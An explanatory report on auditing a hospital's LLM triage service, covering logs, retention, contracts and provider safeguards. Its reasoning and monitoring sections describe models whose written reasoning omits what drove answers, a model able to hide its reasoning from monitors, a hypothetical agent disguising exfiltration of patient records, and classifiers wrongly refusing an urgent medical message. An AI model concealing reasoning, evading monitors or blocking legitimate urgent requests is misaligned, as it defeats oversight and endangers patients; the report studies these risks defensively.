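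A court can also override a provider's deletion schedule. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary API customers as well as ChatGPT users, but gave them no new way to read the logs. OpenAI said the order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, since there was nothing to preserve. In October 2025, the court ended the duty to preserve new logs, with effect from 26 September, but OpenAI still had to keep those it had already saved.

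The exception most likely to affect a hospital's choice of model covers the most capable models. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for these Covered Models on every platform, because it can detect some attacks only by comparing many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. A hospital with zero data retention that requested Claude Fable 5 would get an error. It could allow retention for one workspace (a separate section of its account) and keep zero retention in the others, but the change would apply only to later requests, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a workspace*.

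OpenAI took a different approach that August, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) described "Private Safety Processing", which looks for patterns across requests while their content stays in storage the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. It could still keep content itself, because its November terms let it withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models after written notice. Under one of the replacement arrangements, OpenAI staff may read content that its classifiers flag.

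Anthropic moved in a similar direction in September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that keeps monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account and sends warnings to the customer's staff. The system was due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications, but Anthropic could withdraw this option, according to its *Covered Models* (24 November 2026).

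Both designs would let the hospital keep data that the provider might otherwise hold. They don't replace the hospital's own log, because they are designed to detect misuse and wouldn't record which queue the hospital's software chose. Anthropic's system analyses a rolling window of traffic.

Where Anthropic retains content, an eligible customer can ask for a record of when Anthropic staff look at it. Each entry gives the time, the department, a reason and the message ID, but not the employee's name. Entries arrive within two business days. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* explains that a customer can match an entry to a request only if the customer stored the ID returned with the answer. The record excludes automated processing and isn't available for Claude in Microsoft Foundry.

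### A log entry for one decision

Facchini's start-up funding study has no record of the model names returned in September 2025. For three of the four models, but not for GPT-4.1, Facchini could partly make up for this with the providers' bills, whose input token totals agreed with the study's own records to within a few per cent. From September 2026, the software stored both the requested and the returned name for every call, and the two always matched.

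The study also shows why the hospital should keep the model's raw answer as well as the label its software extracts. Of Facchini's 248,400 answers, 251 broke the required format. Because the full text was available, a fixed rule could recover the decision from all 251. Leaving them out would have biased the results for one model, because its misformatted answers were concentrated among certain founders and at certain hours.

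For the message about the tight chest, a useful entry would look like this:

| Field | Example | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Request number and attempt | 48,213, first attempt | Whether entries are missing or repeated |
| Times | Sent 22:14:07 UTC, answered 22:14:09 UTC, 2 November 2026 | Which provider changes came before the answer |
| Host and endpoint | Claude API, Messages | Who ran the model |
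| Requested model ID | claude-sonnet-4-6 | What the hospital asked for |
| Returned model ID | claude-sonnet-4-6 | What the host reported |
| Host's response ID | The ID in Anthropic's response | Whether the host has a matching record |
| Full input | The patient's message and version 12 of the instructions | Exactly what the hospital sent |
| Settings | Temperature 0, reasoning off, length limit | Whether the request matched the tested configuration |
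| Tool calls | None | What outside information the model used |
| Raw output | "routine", with the reason the model stopped | What the model answered |
| Action | Routine queue | What the workflow did with the answer |
| Software version | Triage program 3.4.1 | Whether the hospital's own code had changed |

With this entry, the auditor could tell within minutes that the model had returned "routine" and that the hospital's software had followed it. If the raw output had been "urgent", the fault would lie in the hospital's code. The entry still has gaps, because a provider may not return the model's full reasoning or the decisions of its safety filters.

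The time of a request matters most when the model name doesn't identify a specific version. If the hospital had used the alias chat-latest, requests on 6 October and 8 October could show the same name even though OpenAI had changed the model in between. The log should record the time in UTC (coordinated universal time), since local clocks repeat an hour when summer time ends.

The log needs to include both the request and the result of each tool call. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released healthcare configurations of several models that search a dedicated index of medical sources. If the hospital used one of these, the same search could return different pages a month later, so an auditor would need the pages the model originally received.

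The hospital's software should write the first half of the entry before it sends the request and add the rest when the answer arrives. Otherwise, a crash between the two could leave no trace of a patient's message in the log. Some software kits can produce part of the entry automatically. Anthropic's kit for building agents can record each prompt, API request, error and tool result, but only after the deployer switches this on.

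Protecting a year of patients' messages and deleting them on time would be difficult. Storage would not be a serious obstacle, since a year's log would fill less than 4 gigabytes if the hospital received 1,000 messages a day and each entry took 10 kilobytes.

### Detecting later changes to the log

The log is also evidence about the hospital, whose own administrators can edit it. After a complaint, someone could change "routine" to "urgent" in the raw output and blame the software supplier. A cryptographic hash, the digital fingerprint mentioned earlier for model files, can expose such an edit. It turns data of any length into a short code, and changing one letter produces a completely different code.

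The hospital can chain the entries together by including the previous hash in each new one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". If someone altered entry 48,213, its hash and every later hash would change.

Whoever altered the entry could also recalculate all the later hashes in under a minute, so the hospital would send the last hash of each day to someone outside its control, such as the auditor. The auditor could later recalculate the chain from the stored entries and compare the result with the hash the hospital sent.

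Facchini's records show why the date of the deposit matters. The paper gives one hash for the identical prompt files from September 2025 and September 2026. Because the paper was published in November 2026, the hash can't prove by itself that the first file existed in 2025. A hash deposited with a third party in September 2025 would have proved this.

Write-once storage blocks attempts to overwrite or delete a file until a set date, so the original entry survives. A hash chain can show that somebody changed an entry but can't restore the original, so it makes sense to use both. The auditor should ask whether any administrator can shorten the storage period or remove the lock, because some systems allow this.

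Neither method shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the host reported the wrong model name, the chain would preserve that error. An edit made at noon would also go undetected if the hospital did not deposit that day's first hash until midnight.

Missing entries are harder to find than altered ones. A gap in consecutive request numbers reveals a deleted entry, but not a message that the software never numbered. Checking the log against the bill is too coarse, because if the hospital sent 30,000 messages a month and accepted a 2% difference, 600 could be missing. It would do better to compare the log with the list of messages in the separate system patients use to send them.

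A permanent log also conflicts with the duty to delete patients' data. The hospital can resolve this by keeping the text outside the chain and putting only a hash of it inside:

cᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the text and rᵢ is a long random number stored with it. When the text is due for deletion, the hospital deletes both, and the auditor can still verify the rest of the chain. The random number is necessary because some texts are easy to guess. If the hospital hashed the one-word answer alone, anyone could hash "urgent" and "routine" and see which matched.

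### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act may require a European hospital to keep logs if its AI system counts as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems for triaging emergency patients, but a lawyer would have to judge whether that covers a service that sorts ordinary messages. The service might also count as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside certification.

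Three articles deal with logs:

- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use.
- **Article 19** requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.
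- **Article 26** places the same six-month minimum on deployers, again for logs under their control and with the same exception.

The Act defines the "provider" as the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The hospital built its triage service around someone else's model, so it could be both the provider and the deployer of that service. It could not meet the six-month minimum for keeping logs by relying on a host that deletes its copies after 30 days.

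An amendment postponed these duties a few days before they were due to apply in August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Six months may be too short for the hospital's own purposes, since a patient can bring a claim for an injury years later. Article 12 refers to "events" but doesn't list full prompts and answers among them, so a log could comply and still lack the detail needed to reconstruct the decision about the tight chest. None of the three articles requires hash chains or write-once storage, so a hospital could keep its logs for the required time in a file that any administrator can edit.

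## Hidden reasoning, safety filters and rerouting

The log entry for the message about the tight chest records what the hospital sent and the response it received. In between, the model may have written several hundred words of reasoning, a safety classifier may have intervened, or a different model may have written the answer. The hospital can record some of this, but only if the provider returns it and the hospital's software reads the right part of the response.

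### What providers return of a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which improves their results on difficult tasks. Developers also call it "thinking" or a "chain of thought".

The table below draws on Anthropic's *Thinking* (25 November 2026), OpenAI's guide to reasoning models (22 November 2026) and Google's *Gemini thinking* (13 May 2026). The last row comes from OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, which covers the company's open-weight models.

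| Source | Full text | Summary | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Responses endpoint | No | If the customer asks for it | By default when OpenAI doesn't store the response |
| Anthropic | No | By default up to Claude 4.6; on request for newer models | Yes |
| Google, Gemini API | No | If the customer asks for it; may be empty | Yes |
| gpt-oss | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |

With the full reasoning text, an auditor can read exactly what the model wrote before it answered. A summary is weaker evidence because at Anthropic a different model writes it. If the first model had written that a tight chest was just anxiety, the summary might leave that sentence out, and the auditor could not tell.

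The encrypted copy contains all of Claude's reasoning, but only Anthropic can decrypt it. The customer can send it back in a later request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. The hospital could therefore keep a complete record of the reasoning for years and still be unable to read it.

OpenAI and Google also report how many tokens the model used for reasoning. That number is more reliable than the reported settings, because if a customer raises the reasoning effort partway through an OpenAI conversation, the response still shows the original level.

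Changing models can remove reasoning from the log without causing an error. When a customer turns reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returns a summary by default, but Claude Opus 4.7 and later models return an empty field unless the customer asks for a summary. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* describes an earlier reduction, from full reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a summary in the Claude 4 models.

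An API may not return summaries even when the user requests them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's API left out up to 80% of GPT-6 Astra's summaries during long simulated cyberattacks, according to the technology news site The Stack. A triage request is much shorter, so the hospital might lose fewer, but it should count how many are missing before relying on the summaries.

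The documentation can also mislead an auditor about whether the reasoning on the screen is complete. Google Cloud's *Thinking* (26 August 2026) says customers can view the "full thinking process" in Agent Studio, Google's tool for trying out prompts, but later calls what Agent Studio displays a "summarized thought process".

### Why providers withhold it

Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as its reason for returning only summaries of its models' reasoning. One kind of misuse is distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's output. OpenAI cites distillation as its reason for discarding stored reasoning when a customer switches to a different model family or another organisation's account.

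Safety is another reason to hide raw reasoning. OpenAI advises companies that run gpt-oss not to show it to end users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal rules from the company's own instructions. These risks are a good reason to hide it from patients, but not from an auditor.

OpenAI's precautions for developing and using GPT-6 Astra internally include monitoring everything the model does, "including chains of thought", according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. A customer investigating an error has less of the model's reasoning to work with than OpenAI's staff would.

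The hospital can't get around this by asking for the reasoning in the answer. Several recent Claude models may refuse such a request, even if it's only a field called "reasoning" in the output format. Anthropic does allow a short explanation of the answer, so a programmer who wants one sentence with each label should ask for an "explanation" and check that the new format doesn't cause refusals.

### How far visible reasoning explains an answer

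Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. A model could write about a patient's age and symptoms but choose "routine" because the message was politely worded. An auditor who read that reasoning would get a plausible but wrong explanation of the error.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions without a hint, then with one that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

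The hints were artificial, and both models tested are now old. But outsiders can't easily repeat the test on a current Claude model, because they would be reading a summary of its reasoning. If the summary didn't mention the hint, they couldn't tell whether the Claude model or the model that wrote the summary had left it out.

The percentages also depend on how researchers decide that a piece of reasoning mentions a hint, which is the subject of *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026). Most of the evidence covers few models. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), earlier studies looked almost entirely at proprietary models or a single open-weight family, usually DeepSeek's. The paper also cites a finding that unfaithful reasoning tends to be longer, so a high token count isn't a sign of careful reasoning.

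*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) used a different test on 16 models. It removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. It also gave the model each sentence alone to see whether it produced the same answer. If the model had worked through the steps in order, removing one should often change the answer, and a single step should rarely be enough to produce it.

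The tasks were judging whether film reviews were positive or negative and solving school mathematics problems. For the general-purpose models, which included GPT-5.4 and a Claude Opus model, removing a sentence of reasoning changed the answer less than 18% of the time. The study calls such reasoning "decorative". Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step depended on their steps much more. Producing reasoning did not by itself make a model depend on it. In Grok-4's reasoning mode, removing a sentence changed the answer on film reviews only 1.4% of the time, less often than in its ordinary mode.

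A low score doesn't prove that the reasoning was irrelevant. Suppose the model wrote one sentence about the tight chest and another about pain in the left arm. Either symptom would justify "urgent", so removing one sentence would leave the label unchanged even though both had influenced it. Still, sorting patients' messages is more like sorting film reviews than doing mathematics, so the model's reasoning on the hospital's task will probably be a poor guide to why it chose a label.

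METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is more optimistic about what reasoning can reveal. It argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a model has to write its steps down when a problem is too hard to solve without them. This is less reassuring for triage, where a capable model could probably choose a label without writing any steps down.

Models may also come to rely less on written reasoning for hard problems. According to the AI news publication Transformer, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a human expert about half an hour without writing any reasoning. In another test, researchers told models to answer a question while reasoning about something else, and only Astra succeeded. OpenAI acknowledged that this ability "reduces the trustworthiness" of reasoning as a way to detect misalignment.

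The hospital can use the model's reasoning as a source of ideas to test. If a reasoning summary mentions the message's polite wording, the hospital can write a blunter version, send each version ten times and compare the labels. That would show whether the wording affects the answer, even if the summary is inaccurate.

### Instructions that the provider adds

Providers document some of what they add to a request. Anthropic, for example, writes the reasoning settings into the prompt, so changing a setting changes the text the model reads. Anthropic explains this because it affects the cost of reusing stored prompts. It also prevents an auditor from reconstructing the full input from the hospital's instructions and the patient's message alone.

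A provider can add a "harness" to a model, meaning the software and instructions around it. OpenAI's healthcare configurations combine a model with a harness designed for clinical questions, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't list what the harness adds. A hospital that tested gpt-6.2-sol would need to repeat the test if it switched to gpt-6.2-sol-healthcare, even though both use the same underlying model.

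### An urgent message that a filter blocks

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* described safety classifiers that could decline requests to one model, Claude Fable 5. By 24 November, Anthropic listed six models with such classifiers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not on the list, so the hospital could first encounter these refusals when it moved to a successor.

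Suppose it has moved to Claude Sonnet 5.5. A laboratory technician writes that she cut her hand on a broken culture dish two days ago, names the bacterium and says she has had a fever since the morning. A classifier wrongly flags her message as a request about dangerous laboratory methods. Anthropic warns that legitimate life-science work can trigger its "bio" category.

The API returns HTTP 200, the code for a successful request, with an empty answer and "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. If the hospital's software looks for the word "urgent" and treats everything else as routine, the technician's message goes into the routine queue. No error alarm goes off because the API didn't return an error, and a nurse may not open the message until the next day.

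The hospital's test would probably not have revealed this. If a classifier blocked one message in 1,000 and the hospital received 1,000 messages a day, it would lose about one a day. A random set of 400 messages would have a 67% chance of containing no blocked messages. The hospital should write extra test messages about overdoses, poisonings, infections and self-harm, the subjects most likely to trigger a filter.

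Anthropic says the "bio" category produces few false positives, and charges for refusals in that category for that reason, but gives no figure. Even an average across all customers wouldn't show the false positive rate for a service that receives messages from people who have been poisoned or infected, because few customers receive them.

A simple fix is for the software to check the stop reason before it reads the answer, and to send any message without a valid label straight to a nurse. The software should also discard partial answers, because a classifier can stop the model partway through. The log should store the refusal's category, though this can be blank.

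### Fallback to another model

The hospital can also have another Claude model answer a refused request. On Anthropic's API and the Anthropic-managed service on Google Cloud, a beta setting does this automatically, and without it the request stays refused. The hospital can choose "default", which lets Anthropic pick the model, or name up to three models in order.

The response's model field identifies the model that answered. When Claude Fable 5 declines a request and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, the field reads "claude-opus-4-8", a marker shows where the switch occurred, and the usage record lists both attempts. Logging both the requested and returned model IDs would catch most of these switches.

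However, there are two cases in which a careless log would miss one:

- When a customer receives an answer piece by piece (streaming), the first piece names the model in use at that moment. If a classifier stops that model partway through, the name of its replacement appears only later.
- After a switch, Anthropic sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those responses carry no marker, because no model declined anything, so the software has to read the model field.

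"Default" is convenient but hard to validate, because Anthropic chooses the fallback according to the kind of refusal, doesn't publish the choices for each model, and can change them. Some kinds of refusal have no fallback. The hospital would do better to name a model that it has tested on its 400 messages, because the fallback would handle the messages that a classifier flagged.

The hospital may have little choice of fallback model. UK AISI's documentation for Inspect, its software for testing models, lists Claude Opus 4.8 as the only fallback that Anthropic permits for Claude Fable 5. If that model is overloaded, the hospital gets the original refusal, so it would still need a nurse as the last resort.

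Anthropic's batch service doesn't support automatic fallback, and it marks a refused request as "succeeded". If the hospital reran its 400 messages in a batch, it would test a different path from the one patients' messages take.

The same model also needs different code on different platforms. On Bedrock, customers retry refused Fable 5 requests themselves. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* describes a credit that spares them from paying twice to store the conversation. A hospital that moved from Anthropic's API to Bedrock without rewriting its code for handling refusals could lose its fallback.

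Providers can also intervene without telling customers. Tech Jacks Solutions, drawing on press reports, claims that during Claude Fable 5's first two days, some flagged requests got deliberately weaker answers with no notice to developers, and that Anthropic then replaced this with a visible fallback. If this second-hand account is right, customer logs from those two days can't show which answers were affected.

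### Filters that the customer can adjust

Cloud platforms offer filters of their own. The table shows how the settings worked in 2025, and they may have changed since.

| Platform | What customers could change | Result when a filter blocked the input |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry, OpenAI models | Strictness for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm; switching a filter off needed Microsoft's approval | An HTTP 400 error |
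| Amazon Bedrock | Optional "guardrails" with adjustable filters and banned topics or words | A successful response containing the customer's own blocking message |
| Google Cloud, Gemini models | Thresholds for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content | A successful response with a reason for the block and no answer |

Microsoft's self-harm filter is a problem for the hospital because it can block messages about overdoses, which nurses need to see quickly. The hospital could relax the filter and rerun its test messages, so this kind of filter is much easier to audit than one with hidden rules. The three platforms also report blocks differently, so software that handles them correctly on Foundry could fail on Google Cloud.

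The developer's filter still applies when a customer relaxes the platform's. For example, Claude Fable 5 can refuse a request on Bedrock even if the customer has set up no guardrail. The provider may also treat customers differently. According to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher-risk.

### OpenAI's monitoring of agents

On 3 September 2026, together with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a system that checks whether an agent (a model that takes actions with software tools) is following its user's instructions. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the system reviews the model's reasoning and actions in situations such as accessing sensitive data or making destructive changes. If the system finds a possible problem, it can stop the conversation.

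A service that returns only "urgent" or "routine" gives it little to check. But suppose the hospital adds an agent that opens patients' records and books appointments. What OpenAI monitors then depends on how the hospital's software connects:

| Request | Monitored | Can be stopped automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Responses endpoint, with stored reasoning, a continuous connection (WebSockets) or OpenAI's shortening of long conversations | Yes | Yes |
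| Responses endpoint, without any of these | Yes | No, but the customer can receive alerts |
| Chat Completions endpoint | No | No |

OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about whether the requests in the middle row are monitored. *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* (10 September 2026) lists only the requests in the top row as monitored. The hospital should ask OpenAI which description is right. The hospital couldn't avoid the monitoring by using Chat Completions, because GPT-6 Astra can use tools only through the Responses endpoint.

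The checks run alongside the agent's work, so they can come too late to prevent an action. If the agent cancelled ten appointments and OpenAI then stopped it, the appointments would stay cancelled. The hospital's software would receive the error code "misalignment_policy_violation", and there is no general way to resume the conversation. OpenAI advises customers to keep their records, have someone review what the agent did, and avoid retrying automatically. The hospital would also need someone to finish the agent's work, including any urgent messages it had not reached.

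An auditor would learn only part of the reason, because the alert gives a category of concern rather than a full report. Even the category may be missing if the hospital has zero data retention. OpenAI states that the alerts are not a complete audit history. The hospital would have to match each alert to its own log using the request and response IDs.

The case for this kind of monitoring is that OpenAI can read the full reasoning and the hospital can't. An agent might plan to copy patients' records to an outside address but make the step look harmless in its visible output. OpenAI's system might catch the plan in the reasoning, even when nobody at the hospital was watching. A small deployer would struggle to build a comparable system.

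The hospital can't test the rules. It doesn't know what level of suspicion stops a conversation, and it can't run the monitor on past cases to see which ones the monitor would have stopped. OpenAI acknowledges that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate work, but its guide gives no rate for either error. GPT-6 Astra can also control its own reasoning, which makes that reasoning less reliable evidence for the monitor.

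For an agent that can change patients' records, the extra check is probably worthwhile even if it occasionally stops the agent wrongly, as long as staff can take over. The hospital should still limit what the agent can do and require a person to approve serious actions, because it can test those safeguards itself.

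## Contract rights over changes, audits and exit

The hospital can test its own safeguards, but it has to rely on promises about what a provider will do next year. Many of the useful promises, such as Anthropic's 60 days' notice before it retires a model, are on web pages that the provider can edit.

### Signed terms and editable pages

A deployer's deal with a provider usually consists of several documents, and they don't bind the provider equally.

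| Document | Who can change it | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Order form signed by both sides | Both sides together | Price, quantity, length of service |
| Standard online agreement | Provider, usually after notice | Liability, termination, updates |
| Service-specific terms and policies | Provider, after notice or posting | Rules for particular products and uses |
| Documentation and changelogs | Provider, at any time | Pinned IDs, retirement notice, default settings |

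A large customer may also get a service-level agreement, which usually promises that the service will be available for a certain share of the time. That promise doesn't cover accuracy, so a model that answered every request but marked every message routine would still meet it.

The order form is the best place for a promise about the model. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement gave the order form priority over all the other documents if they conflicted. It also exempted order forms signed by both sides from most later updates to the agreement and its policies, but this exemption didn't cover orders placed through an automated web page.

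OpenAI has since replaced the May 2025 version with one dated 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, found the newer version still posted on 21 October 2026. The clause on leaving after an update has the same wording in both versions. The hospital's lawyer should check the other May 2025 clauses described here against the current text.

The customer's protection from updated terms did not fully cover services or features that OpenAI launched after the customer signed. Any updated terms relating to them applied from the customer's first use. A hospital that switched to a successor model mid-contract because its old one was retired might therefore accept new terms by sending the first request.

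A provider's promise may also not be binding if it is in the wrong document. OpenAI's agreement cancelled any terms in a customer's purchase order and replaced all earlier communications on the same subject. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), since replaced by a newer version, a customer could change the terms only in writing signed by both parties. If a salesperson emailed the hospital that a model would stay available until 2028, the hospital should ask for that promise in the signed order form.

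The order form should also state that it prevails over all other contract terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, take priority over the customer's agreement if the two conflict. The 2025 agreement put order forms above the service terms, so the two rules are probably compatible, but a hospital shouldn't have to argue about this after an incident. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* likewise override its main agreement for the services they cover.

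Under the same OpenAI terms, the services "are not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition", and the customer is responsible for complying with the law in medical uses. A hospital needs to discuss these terms before it buys anything, and to ask a lawyer whether sorting messages by urgency counts as diagnosis. It should also describe its use in the order form so that OpenAI can't later object that it didn't know.

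Documentation may have some contractual force. In the 2025 agreement, OpenAI warranted that its services would conform "in all material respects" with its documentation, including its public documentation. A customer who received 92 days' notice for GPT-4.1 instead of the documented six months could argue that OpenAI had broken this warranty. OpenAI could reply that its safety and compliance exception applied, or that it was free to edit the documentation page. The hospital would be in a stronger position if it attached a dated copy of that page to its order form. Under its 2024 terms, Anthropic gave no such warranty and supplied the service "as is" and "as available".

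### Facchini's reading of six firms' terms

On 29 October 2026, Facchini read the public terms of OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral, Anthropic and Together AI. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay stable or that the firm would announce changes to it. Every firm reserved the right to change or discontinue its service. Facchini's summary table covers five of the six:

| Firm | Facchini's reading of its contract |
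|---|---|
| OpenAI | May update its services; the customer may leave if functionality is materially reduced |
| Google | May discontinue any API at any time without liability |
| Mistral | May change its terms on 30 days' notice; gives "reasonable" notice before discontinuing a service, with no number of days |
| Together AI | Gives no guarantee of stability without an order form; the terms of third-party models apply |
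| Anthropic | May end the contract for its own convenience on 30 days' notice |

Facchini's finding about notice is slightly too broad as worded. OpenAI has to tell customers about an update that materially reduces functionality, and Mistral has to give some notice before discontinuing a service. Neither promise is tied to a particular model, as Facchini says elsewhere in the paper. In Facchini's view, the contracts let customers leave but don't entitle them to a stable model.

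Seven of Facchini's 43 coded passages support this finding. Relying on one coder and a language model matters less here than it would for a subtle judgment, because anyone can check whether a clause exists. A larger limitation is that Facchini read only public terms. Facchini acknowledges that enterprise contracts may differ. The finding therefore applies to a hospital that accepts the standard terms, but it doesn't show what a group of forty hospitals could negotiate. The entry for Together AI suggests that an order form can add a guarantee the standard terms lack.

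Microsoft and AWS, which were not among the six, both publish retirement rules. Customers should check whether those rules are part of the contract or appear only in documentation. A customer of a cloud-operated platform may also have two contracts. In an older copy of its terms for Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic had customers agree that it was not responsible for Bedrock or any other AWS service. Under those terms, a promise from Anthropic to keep the weights fixed would not have covered the serving layer that Amazon ran.

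### What a right to leave is worth

OpenAI's exit right gives customers so little time that it is useful only to those that have already validated another model. After OpenAI gives notice that an update materially reduces functionality, the customer has five business days to decide whether to terminate, and must then give 30 days' notice. If OpenAI's notice arrived on a Monday and the hospital used all five days, the contract would end about 37 days after OpenAI's notice. Validating a replacement would take the hospital another 83 days.

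The hospital may never receive such a notice, because OpenAI's wording fits the removal of a feature better than a change in behaviour. A model that began marking a larger share of urgent messages as routine would still have all its functions, and OpenAI could truthfully describe it as faster and better on average.

Leaving may also cost money. Under the 2025 agreement, any unpaid part of a minimum spending commitment became due when the contract ended, unless the customer had terminated "for cause". The agreement did not define that phrase, so a customer who left because of an update could be billed for services it would never use. The hospital could ask for a clause waiving the remaining commitment if it leaves because of an update.

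The time limit was even harder to meet for a reduction in security. The customer had five business days from the update itself to terminate, and the clause did not require OpenAI to announce the update. To catch a reduction in time, somebody at the hospital would have had to compare the security page with an earlier copy every week.

Anthropic's customers can end the contract whenever they like, and Anthropic can end it for any reason on 30 days' notice, or immediately if it believes that the law prohibits the service. ConductAtlas' *Termination for Convenience and Immediate Termination* recorded Anthropic's termination clause in May 2026, and the 2024 terms had the same clause. Facchini found the 30-day right still in place in October. Anthropic could therefore end the whole contract in half the time that it promises in its documentation for retiring a single model. This may rarely matter,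 since Anthropic has little reason to drop a paying hospital, but a hospital planning for continuity can't count on more notice than the contract guarantees.

Neither provider's standard terms would properly compensate the hospital for a harmful error. OpenAI's 2025 agreement and Anthropic's 2024 terms both capped most liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months and excluded indirect losses. If the hospital had spent $5,000 on triage in that period, it could normally recover no more than that. OpenAI's agreement also required customers to cover third-party claims arising from their applications. If the patient with the tight chest sued OpenAI over the delay, OpenAI could ask the hospital to pay.

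The hospital should ask for remedies that keep the service running, such as continued access to the old model, because a right to damages would be worth little under such a cap.

### Clauses to ask for

| Clause | What an auditor could verify | Evidence that providers grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version for a stated period | That the provider owed the hospital the model it tested | None in the public contracts Facchini read; OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity |
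| Notice of serving-layer changes | Which changes came before a shift in answers | None in those contracts |
| Parallel run of old and new versions | How the two versions sorted the same messages | OpenAI recommends a comparison but doesn't guarantee a period for it |
| Incident notice | Which answers a fault may have affected | OpenAI and Anthropic announce some faults and changes publicly |
| Log access | Whether the provider's record matches the hospital's | Some logs and exports, depending on the product |
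| Audit rights | Whether the provider follows its own procedures | OpenAI and Anthropic supply reports by outside auditors |
| Exit help | Whether the hospital could move without a gap | None in OpenAI's 2025 or Anthropic's 2024 terms |

A clause that fixes the model version should name the model ID, the dates and what "fixed" covers. For example, the hospital's contract could say that a given ID will refer to the same weights at the same numerical precision from 1 March 2027 to 29 February 2028. It could also require 180 days' notice before the provider retires the model, which would allow 30 days to choose a successor, 120 to validate it and 30 to run both side by side. For an open-weight model that someone else hosts, the clause can include the fingerprint of the published files.

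The provider will probably insist on an exception for safety and legal reasons, and refusing one would be unreasonable because a provider that discovers a dangerous fault has to be able to act quickly. But the hospital can require the provider to state in writing which exception it is using and why. OpenAI gave customers no such statement about GPT-4.1.

OpenAI's deprecation policy is the best evidence that a provider may keep an old model running for one customer. Under the policy, customers may "in some cases" be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date through OpenAI's sales team. The policy lists no price, minimum length or conditions. Even a short arrangement would have covered the 28 days that the hospital lacked with GPT-4.1. The hospital should ask for a price before signing the original order, because after the retirement notice it will have no other quick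 way to keep the model.

A contract clause that covers only the model doesn't protect the tools around it. On 3 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its Agent Builder and its reusable prompts, a feature for storing instructions on its servers, on 30 November. Its evaluation tools have the same shutdown date. Customers had 180 days' notice, but OpenAI's stated minimum notice periods apply only to models. A hospital that had stored its instructions and test results in these tools would have to move both even if its model stayed available, so it would be safer keeping the originals itself.

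A clause requiring notice of serving-layer changes would give the hospital the change dates that providers leave out of their documentation. If accuracy fell, the hospital could check whether the provider had changed something shortly before, then run its reference set before and after the next change.

Providers have good reasons to resist a broad requirement to announce changes in advance. They change shared systems constantly, warning thousands of customers could delay an urgent repair, and details of a new safety filter could help people evade it. They might accept a narrower clause that requires advance notice of planned changes to numerical precision, hidden instructions and defaults, and notice within one business day after an urgent security change. The notice could give the date and type of change without describing how a filter works.

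Facchini recommends that the provider include in every response the requested model ID, the model that answered and a fingerprint of the configuration. The hospital could then find the exact message at which the fingerprint changed, though the contract would need to define which changes must alter the fingerprint.

OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both the old and new models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before they switch. The hospital can do this while both models are available. It needs a contractual right to a parallel run for cases like Google's redirect of Gemini 3.7 Flash, where the old model disappeared on the day of the announcement.

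Thirty days of live messages, at 1,000 a day, would give the hospital 30,000 pairs of labels to add to its 400-message test. If the models disagreed on 3% of them, nurses would have 900 messages to review, or 30 a day. If a safety classifier blocked one message in 1,000, the run would also include about 30 blocked messages. The hospital would pay for two models that month, and patients' care would still depend on the old one.

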